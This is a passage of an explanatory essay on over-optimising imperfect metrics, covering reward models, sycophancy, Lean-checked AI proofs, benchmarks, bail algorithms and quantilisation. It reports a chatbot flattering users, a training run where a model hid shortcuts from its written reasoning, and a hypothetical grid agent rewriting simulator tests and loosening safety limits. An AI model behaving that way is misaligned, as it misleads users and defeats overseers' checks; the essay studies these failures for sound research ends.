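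Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of *pM*. Slower growth wastes data, and faster growth risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to the budget, which for best-of-*n* sampling means about ten times as many candidate answers.

The theorem supports the first half of this advice better than the second. Beyond the data limit, the ceiling on the gain stops rising, but the proof doesn't show that the gain falls. The proof that a company can get close to the ceiling uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected reward. The theory therefore explains a plateau, but the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal.

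Aouad and colleagues then tested how the best achievable gain grows with the amount of data used to train the proxy. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. These comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts on coding, mathematics and other subjects. They then used each proxy for best-of-*n* sampling on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried various values of *n*, and recorded the highest gain in the judge's score.

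For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M* and 80% for √*M*. The √(ln *M*) curve still fit well when noise reversed about a third of the labels, and also with a second method that reweights the sampled answers instead of picking one.

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* scored 99.0%. It also did slightly better than √(ln *M*) when the labels were noisy, while √(ln *M*) did better for the larger proxies with clean labels. Each curve had two adjustable constants, so the tests checked its shape but not the ceiling of 5.2σ. They also measured the height of the peak, which doesn't show that the best budget grows as the advice says. The tests didn't include human judgements of the answers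 or retraining a chatbot.

### When people approve of the wrong answer

Both sets of experiments use the judge's preferences as the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that real judges can also be wrong. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Training with a reward model that perfectly predicted the human judges' choices would have produced the same behaviour.

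OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the chatbot flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

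OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update's sycophancy by saying that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the chatbot used memory and recent data, and each change had looked good on its own. User ratings may therefore not be the only cause, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early one.

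The checks before release failed because they relied on the same kind of user feedback as the training, a problem that also came up with the hospital algorithm. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. If ratings reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in the test. The other automated tests had good results too, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users seemed to like it, finished the release on 25 April, and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the numbers look good.

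### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

OpenAI's mistake was to reward something it should not have. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found that some errors in a reward score make no difference to reinforcement learning and others help.

Their argument starts from how the training works. In a simplified version, the push on each answer at each moment is

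push = current probability × (its reward − the current average reward)

Answers that score above average become more likely and answers that score below average become less likely, but common answers move much faster than rare ones. The rewards in this example come from one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, while the starting probabilities are invented:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
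|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| All others | 69% | −1 | Negative | Slightly negative |

Under the true reward, training pushes the mediocre answer upwards 26 times as strongly as the best one, and the chatbot soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, only 0.2 below the reward for the best answer. Since the chatbot also hardly ever produces the best answer, training stalls. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given the same score as the bad ones, training pushes only the best answer upwards. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save any amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

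The same reasoning sorts other errors:

- *Harmful:* a bad answer scores higher than the best one, so that training ends up producing it. A common bad answer with a middling score also does harm, because training can stall on it.
- *Harmless:* an answer gets the wrong score but still falls below the current average, so it would have become rarer anyway (unless it was in fact the best answer). An error on a very rare answer also makes little difference.
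- *Helpful:* a common, mediocre answer gets a low score.

The result about rare answers applies to a training run of a given length, and the longer the run, the rarer the answer has to be for the result to hold. If training continues long enough, a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates can still dominate the model's output, much as the rare third output ruined the best of 100 but not the best of five.

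Shang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write answers that satisfied two rules, such as starting with a verb. They compared a reward that gave half a point for each rule satisfied with one that gave a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one rule was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that rule, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. In some of these cases, however, the model learned both rules with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. A model that never satisfies both rules can't learn from the all-or-nothing reward, because every answer scores zero.

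This also raises doubts about how engineers usually choose reward models, which is by the share of comparisons each one gets right. That measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues tried a measure that ignores mistakes where the worse answer still scored below the chatbot's current average. Across four chatbots and 13 reward models, the new measure usually better predicted which reward model would produce the most improvement, as judged by another reward model. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure predicts improvement well.

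The proofs assume a single prompt, a very simple model and exact calculations of each update, and they also describe the speed of training. To use a helpful error, someone has to know which answers are mediocre and be confident that training will find something better.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

An error in the reward can also change what a model reveals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it to check for shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too.

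Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a training run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the answers that go along with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% refers to how often words about shortcuts appeared, which can fall much further than the number of shortcuts mentioned. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

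A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the second is easier when the shortcut still earns reward. Google supported this explanation with a similar run in which the scoring had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The episode was one small run that played no part in any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

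*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a more recent report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given the Google run, such a finding is more reliable if it comes from inspecting the models' work than from reading their reasoning.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

The damage in these cases was limited, and the companies found it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this won't last as AI systems become more capable. The paper considers an agent that learns how its environment works and then picks whatever plan does best by a fixed score. The score depends only on outcomes, as when a designer rewards an agent for curing a disease without specifying how.

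In one example, a utility company uses a very capable coding agent to run its electricity grid and scores it on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves, but the risk of a disastrous blackout goes up. An incompetent agent would do little damage, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

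They define a catastrophe as any average result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the result of a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the result of a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary score, and they assume this result is much worse.

They then prove that avoiding catastrophe takes a minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes:

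bits needed ≥ *D* / *q*

Here *q* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where this average is highest. *D* is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold. The second coin's is the average result of maximising an arbitrary score, plus half the standard deviation of that result. If the first probability is 0.5 and the second is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits.

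The requirement is large because it involves dividing by *q*. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the score has to be accurate for the best available outcome in a great many situations. If *q* is one in a billion, the designer needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' experiment would be too few by a factor of more than 13,000.

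How worrying this is depends on the assumptions. The main theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so learning that a person dislikes one blackout gives no information about how they would feel about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes come in groups of equal value and *q* is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *q* could be as small as in the main theorem, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable and that each plan leads to one definite outcome.

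That seems wrong for many goals. A competent operator can usually bring about *some* year without a major blackout, even though nobody could bring about one exact sequence of sensor readings over that year. If *q* for the group of years without a major blackout is 0.5, the requirement falls from 4 billion bits to 8. Meeting it wouldn't prove that a score is safe, since dangerous outcomes may look very much like good ones to whoever draws up the groups. But the theorem would no longer give a reason to think that a safe score is out of reach. Counting only the comparisons also leaves out a lot of information about what people want, because reward models start out as language models trained on a vast amount of human writing.

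The proof also holds only if nobody changes the score. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days, and Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the score as people watch the agent should help. But for this to help enough, someone has to notice the problem in time. Flattery was easy to see, but the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run were harder to spot, and a blackout might be the first sign that the grid's safety limits had changed.

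Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the best possible plan. Today's developers usually stop training and release a model that no longer learns. Such a model may not be maximising anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it is safe. They claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development, but theorems with these assumptions can't support a claim that broad.

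Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However few bits the designer can supply, some score and some limited amount of optimisation together give a better result than an uninformed policy. The proof limits optimisation by penalising KL divergence from an uninformed policy, and the result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

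This is the same rise before a fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the guaranteed improvement could be tiny, and the proof doesn't show which score to use or how much to optimise it. A developer would have to find the peak by measuring the true reward during optimisation. Gao and colleagues could do this because their gold model gave them the true reward whenever they queried it. A company with a real chatbot has to keep asking people to judge the answers, and they may prefer flattering ones.

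## Where strong optimisation of one metric has worked

The rules of chess determine who has won, so a chess program's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its moves. Its developers can optimise that score as hard as they like without the problem of flattery that chatbot companies face. Mathematicians and weather forecasters have also had good results from optimising one number very hard, though each success is narrower than it first seems.

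### Games

Programs have learned Go and chess by playing millions of games against copies of themselves, with the result of each game as the only score. The goal is to win and the metric counts wins, so there is hardly any difference between the two for optimisation to increase. The best programs have been stronger than any human player for years.

A Go program's win rate still reflects only the opponents it has met. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program found an odd encircling tactic that KataGo handled badly and that a human amateur could learn and use to win. Winning is also the wrong goal if a parent wants a program that gives a child an enjoyable game.

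### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before. A proof either passes or fails, and barring bugs in Lean itself, an invalid proof can't pass, so searching through more candidates wastes effort at worst. This avoids the problem in the earlier example with three outputs, where taking the best of 100 went wrong because one rare output scored too high.

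In September 2026 OpenAI ran a huge search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave some groups of AI agents the versions of the problem that required proving that flows always stay smooth, and other groups the versions that required disproving it. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from.

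A group of about 10,000 agents found a singularity 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

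The Lean check doesn't become less reliable as the agents search harder and produce more proofs. A human referee who had to read thousands of plausible proofs would probably accept a wrong one eventually, and harder search would make the wrong ones more plausible.

The agents could also build on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. But the outside force driving the combined flow was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. As Quanta Magazine explains, the remaining task was to do the same with a smooth force. People working outside mathematics rarely know so exactly what is missing.

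### What the checker leaves to people

Lean guarantees only the statement as typed. People still have to confirm that it means the same as the theorem they had in mind, and mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this could obtain a valid proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. A similar mistake in the statement of a famous problem might make the problem easy, and a stronger search would be more likely to find the easy solution.

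The Navier–Stokes result shows how much can depend on a problem's wording, even when the wording contains no mistake. The official problem has four versions, labelled A to D, and OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* comments that the published details narrow the claim in ways the announcement didn't. A stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force, came ten weeks later, in November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved it with heavy use of AI. Both theorems are true, but only the later one shows what a fluid can do when left alone.

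A correct statement can also fall short of what a user needs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson picks out some of the most important in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One is a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of digits, which had been a barrier since the 1960s. The new running time is roughly *n* × (log *n*)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup>. For numbers with a trillion digits, this would save less than a billionth of the work, even if the new method were otherwise equally quick. Another result shows that a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently with the help of a suitable "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions instantly. This settles a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, but the proof gives no efficient way to build the oracle.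 An engineer who asked for faster multiplication could not use either result, though a theorist may want exactly these theorems.

### True but not yet understood

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for a family of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient program can do it. The proof has a Lean certificate, though some of the other results don't. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

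Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as they had known each other. She found the paper so badly written, with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout, that she couldn't read it without AI help. But she also thought it contained a completely new construction, and that people had a lot to learn from it.

Whether this counts as a success depends on what mathematicians want. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could do it without one. Mathematicians then spent years turning the insight into talks, simpler proofs and eventually textbooks. The medallists fear that if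 AI companies mass-produce answers as a benchmark, mathematicians will get answers without the understanding that used to come with them. In the terms used for the broadband company's reviews, the goal (understanding) used to cause the metric (solved problems), and the AI companies have found another way to raise it.

Henry Cohn argues in more detail in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". Cohn had tried for many years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he counts her success as a gain even for himself, because her solution opened up work that he could contribute to. His opposite example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if it is valid, it has had little influence because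 other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it. Cohn adds that mathematicians get less credit for tidying up a discovery than for making one, so they have little reason to do the work that the AI proofs now need.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI proof may also take a "village" of mathematicians.

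The precedent is good, but people wrote those thousands of pages and could explain their own parts. The results since September are mixed. According to Tao, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have written a human-readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without an outside force. The matching Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable but still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, exists only as Lean code. Aaronson gives its length as 17.4 million lines in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So people can turn these proofs into something others can learn from, but a proof can pass the checker without that step, and people are producing proofs faster than they can explain them.

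An AI agent can rebuild the source code of an old program by writing code, compiling it and comparing the result with the original. If the two files match byte for byte, the new code certainly does what the old code did. If the agent can only compare the programs' behaviour on test inputs, it may miss a difference on some other input. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the code is readable, because code in which every variable has a meaningless name can compile to the same file and still be hard to modify.

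### Hurricanes

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days. The track error of a hurricane forecast is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. After each season, the US National Hurricane Center compares its track and intensity forecasts with what every storm did, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*.

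Google DeepMind introduced an AI model for hurricanes in June 2025. An early analysis of that season, reported by TechSpot, found that the model's forecasts beat both the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts and "consensus" forecasts, which blend several models. The analysis left out the leading European model, though the analyst's data suggested that the European model was unlikely to have done better. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published results in *Nature* showing that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this to about a decade of ordinary progress in meteorology.

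Forecasting a hurricane doesn't change its path, and storms can't game the model. In the earlier example of a bank that charged risky borrowers more interest, by contrast, the prediction helped to cause the defaults. Forecasts issued during a season also come before the outcome exists, so nobody can have trained a model on the answers. Each year brings new storms, so people would soon notice if a model had only learned the quirks of past ones.

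Nevertheless, the choice of error measure matters. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass 100 km north of a port or 100 km south of it. The table shows the average squared error, which is a common quantity for engineers to minimise:

| Forecast | Error if it goes north | Error if it goes south | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of the port | 0 km | 200 km | 20,000 |
| South of the port | 200 km | 0 km | 20,000 |
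| Over the port | 100 km | 100 km | 10,000 |

The best-scoring forecast puts the storm over the port, where it won't go. A model can avoid this problem by producing many possible tracks and being scored on how accurate their probabilities are. An average over all storms can also hide bad performance on the few that strengthen suddenly near a coast, where mistakes lead to the most deaths.

The center's goal is to protect people, which requires a forecast to lead to a warning that people believe and act on. Forecasters treat the models as guidance and correct for their known weaknesses. Better track predictions surely help them, but track error doesn't measure how many people got out in time.

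### Tests that thousands of people reuse

Machine learning researchers have long relied on a similar arrangement, testing models on held-back data much as forecasts are tested against the next day's weather. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end. In practice, researchers repeatedly test on the same popular datasets and keep whatever scores well, which invalidates the statistical guarantee a held-out test is supposed to provide.

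An invented example shows how bad this could get. A test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 51.6% by luck. The contestant can do much better by reversing every set that scored below 50%, which leaves the sets slightly better than chance on this test, and then answering each question by majority vote.

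| What the contestant submits | Score on the reused test | Score on a new test |
|---|---|---|
| One random set | 50% | 50% |
| The best of 1,000 random sets | 51.6% | 50% |
| The majority vote | About 60% | 50% |

Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, shows contestants a public leaderboard during a contest but decides the result on data that it has kept separate. For a while, researchers thought that contestants commonly overfitted, meaning that they fitted their models to accidents of the public test data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) described "clear evidence" of this and cited discussions on Kaggle's blog and user forums.

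In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues checked many Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by this. Public leaderboard rankings predicted rankings on the private data very well, even with thousands of teams in one contest. The 2019 study is much better evidence than the forum discussions, because people tend to write about a contest when the rankings have been upset.

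*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image collections. The researchers collected the new images by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, yet the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting quirks of the old images, the later gains should have shrunk on new ones. The paper's preferred explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new images were slightly harder.

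Strong selection on these benchmarks therefore picked out better models, although it overstated how accurate they would be. Selection worked partly because the tests were large. If 1,000 models are all truly 80% accurate, the luckiest should score about 81.3% on a test of 10,000 images, compared with about 84.1% on a test of 1,000. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by luck. Contestants also had little reason to try the majority-vote trick, since the private data determined who won. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), which reviews six contests, suggests that the public leaderboard may even have helped, because a sudden drop there showed contestants that they had been overfitting to their own validation data.

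Optimising against a smaller test is riskier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines the practice of trying many model settings and keeping those with the best validation score. This did no harm in about 60% of runs. In the rest, the search moved on to settings that had better validation scores but did worse on new data than settings it had already found. Splitting the data repeatedly and averaging the scores greatly reduced the problem compared with using a single held-out set.

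The reassuring results from 2019 don't carry over easily to language models. A Kaggle contestant never sees the private answers, but a language model learns from a large part of the internet, where someone may have posted a benchmark's questions and solutions. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI write that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Comparing results on an old test and a new one of the same type wouldn't reveal either problem, so a model could keep its rank on new questions and still do worse than expected in real work.

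A single ranking can also mislead someone who wants a model for one job. Epoch combines many benchmarks into an overall index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

### Deciding who waits in jail

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to release a defendant or jail them before trial. By law, they are supposed to base much of this decision on a prediction, such as whether the defendant will return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether software could make such predictions better than judges do.

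In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City and simulated using it to rank defendants by risk. In the simulation, crime could fall by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could fall by about 42% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges are supposed to consider under New York law.

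Checking a claim like this is hard because the records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed ones would have done. If judges jail people for good reasons that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, those people may be riskier than they look on paper. The researchers partly got round this by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. With invented figures, for 100 similar defendants each:

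| Who decides | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| A lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| A strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| The lenient judge, then the algorithm jails the 10 it rates riskiest | 80 | 11 |

The lenient judge released all 90 people in the pool from which the algorithm chooses, so the records contain every outcome the comparison needs. The algorithm and the strict judge jail the same number of people, and the algorithm's choices lead to fewer failures. But this comparison works only for jailing *more* people than a lenient judge does. The simulation has to assume how people whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, usually based on similar people who were released, so the largest gains depend partly on that assumption.

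Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges often treat irrelevant details of a case as informative. A computer that applies the same rule to everyone avoids that mistake. This modest advantage doesn't require giving the algorithm any information that the judge lacks.

Judges may care about more than the number the algorithm predicts. An algorithm that reduced missed court dates by releasing more violent people, or by jailing more Black defendants, would score well despite the harm it caused. The researchers checked for this and found that their simulated policy could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. This evidence is stronger than most optimised metrics have, but it leaves out anything the records don't contain, such as a defendant losing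 a job or the care of a child. Crime records also reflect whom the police arrest, which is the labelling problem that Passi and Barocas described.

Simulations also assume that judges follow the software, but in practice they may override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges who received an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, so a ban on overrides would lose some useful knowledge. The hospital doctors who corrected very little of the cost algorithm's bias had a similar record, but their algorithm was predicting the wrong thing. A judge who trusts a score for missed court dates still needs to know what else matters in the case.

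### Work that is hard to grade

A research report or a piece of graphic design has no final score like a game's, and no later event shows whether it was right. Epoch AI tried to measure how well models do this kind of work by giving them tasks its own staff do regularly and grading the results by the standard it expects of an employee. In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, AI failed every task. Hong and colleagues report that in October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65%.

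By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Hong writes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two versions of Claude did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

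Two models that benchmarks can't separate differed by 17 points, which is a good reason not to choose an assistant by its benchmark score. The gap was measured on one organisation's tasks, so its size elsewhere is unknown, and the scores are rising quickly. But Hong also found that the models rated their own output above better work by people. If that is typical, a company can't fix the problem by having a model grade the work and then optimising the grade, because the results would drift towards what the model already tends to produce.

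Software development lies somewhere between a Lean proof and a research report, because a computer can check whether code passes its tests but not whether anyone needed the code. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and measures this by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. If the count doubles and the share of changes that the firm later reverses doesn't rise, that is mildly encouraging, since careless changes made to pad the count would probably be reversed more often. But changes that are harmless and useless would stay in the code.

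Even if all the extra code is useful, software releases may rise much less than coding activity. In another invented firm, writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, each release takes 77% as long as before, so the firm can make 30% more releases. Such a firm would gain more from faster reviews than from still more code. The number of releases is also a limited measure, because a firm can release more software that hardly anybody wants.

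## Limiting the optimisation and checking the goal directly

Few organisations have a metric as dependable as a Lean check or the position of a hurricane. A call centre, for example, can't wait for a better metric, so it has to use a flawed one. It can optimise that metric less aggressively, so that the flaws do less damage, and keep checking directly whether it is meeting its goal.

### Settling for good enough

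The simplest limit is a threshold. Instead of searching for the script with the best score, the invented broadband company could take the first script that scores above an acceptable level. Economists call this *satisficing*. A shorter search is less likely to find a rare script that scores well only because of an error in the metric. But the rule accepts any script that passes, so a program that happens to try the strangest scripts first may choose a strange one.

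Thresholds also change how people behave. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) repeats two observations that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood drew from Soviet production targets. Results bunch around the target, as waiting times in English hospitals did just under four hours. Managers who could far exceed the target hold back ("a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%") because a big success would bring a harder target the next year.

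Another option is to maximise the metric but stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that assumes a limit on the angle between metric and goal, and stops once further optimisation is no longer guaranteed to improve every goal within that angle. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every case, but because it guards against the worst case, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to weaker optimisation for the same reason, arguing that it also makes an agent worse at the things its designers want, and that the extra safety is unlikely to be worth that loss.

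The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent's rewards reach. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If it is rewarded only for passing the tests, it can learn to write weak tests. In *myopic* training, the reward for writing the tests depends on whether an overseer approves of them, and passing them later doesn't increase that reward. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method kept language models from learning such multi-step tricks. It wouldn't stop a model from fooling the overseer in a single step.

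### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Satisficing doesn't specify how to choose among the options that pass, but Jessica Taylor's *quantilisation* (2016) does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Quantilisation makes extreme choices such as causing a crash unlikely, without anyone having to list them.

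It starts from the options people ordinarily choose and how often they choose each one. Rank these by the metric, keep the top 10%, and pick one at random, in the same proportions as before. Each option in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and every other option becomes impossible. So for every option,

new probability ≤ 10 × ordinary probability

Multiplying both sides by the harm each option does, then adding up over all the options, gives

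expected harm ≤ 10 × ordinary expected harm

The multiplier is 100 for the top 1%, and 1/*q* for a top fraction *q*. The proof assumes that harm is never negative, but nobody has to know which options are harmful or why the metric overrates them. Suppose one ordinary script in 10,000 wipes customers' routers, at a cost of £1 million. The expected cost of an ordinary choice is then £100. If the metric wrongly ranks that script first, a program that maximises the metric will cost the company £1 million, while choosing at random from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most £1,000.

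The limit applies to a single choice. If a disaster takes two bad choices in a row, and the company quantilises each separately, the disaster can become 100 times as likely. If it takes ten, the disaster can become ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans and choosing from the top 10% keeps the increase to a factor of ten, but this requires a realistic collection of ordinary plans. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy set of options would come from. People's past choices are one source, but a program that draws only on these can't discover anything new.

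*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on what the metric leaves out. If the metric omits only harms, quantilisation offers the best guarantee available. If it also omits benefits, ordinary behaviour may look safe because large benefits cancel out large harms, and the top 10% may contain the harms without the benefits. If there is no limit on the size of the omitted harms and benefits, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour comes with any guarantee.

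Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing them. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but the metric rewarded it for leaning forward. A program that maximised the metric leaned over and fell. Quantilisers, which imitated only the recordings with the highest metric scores, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with a program that imitated all the recordings, the quantiliser that used the top 1% did clearly better with the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

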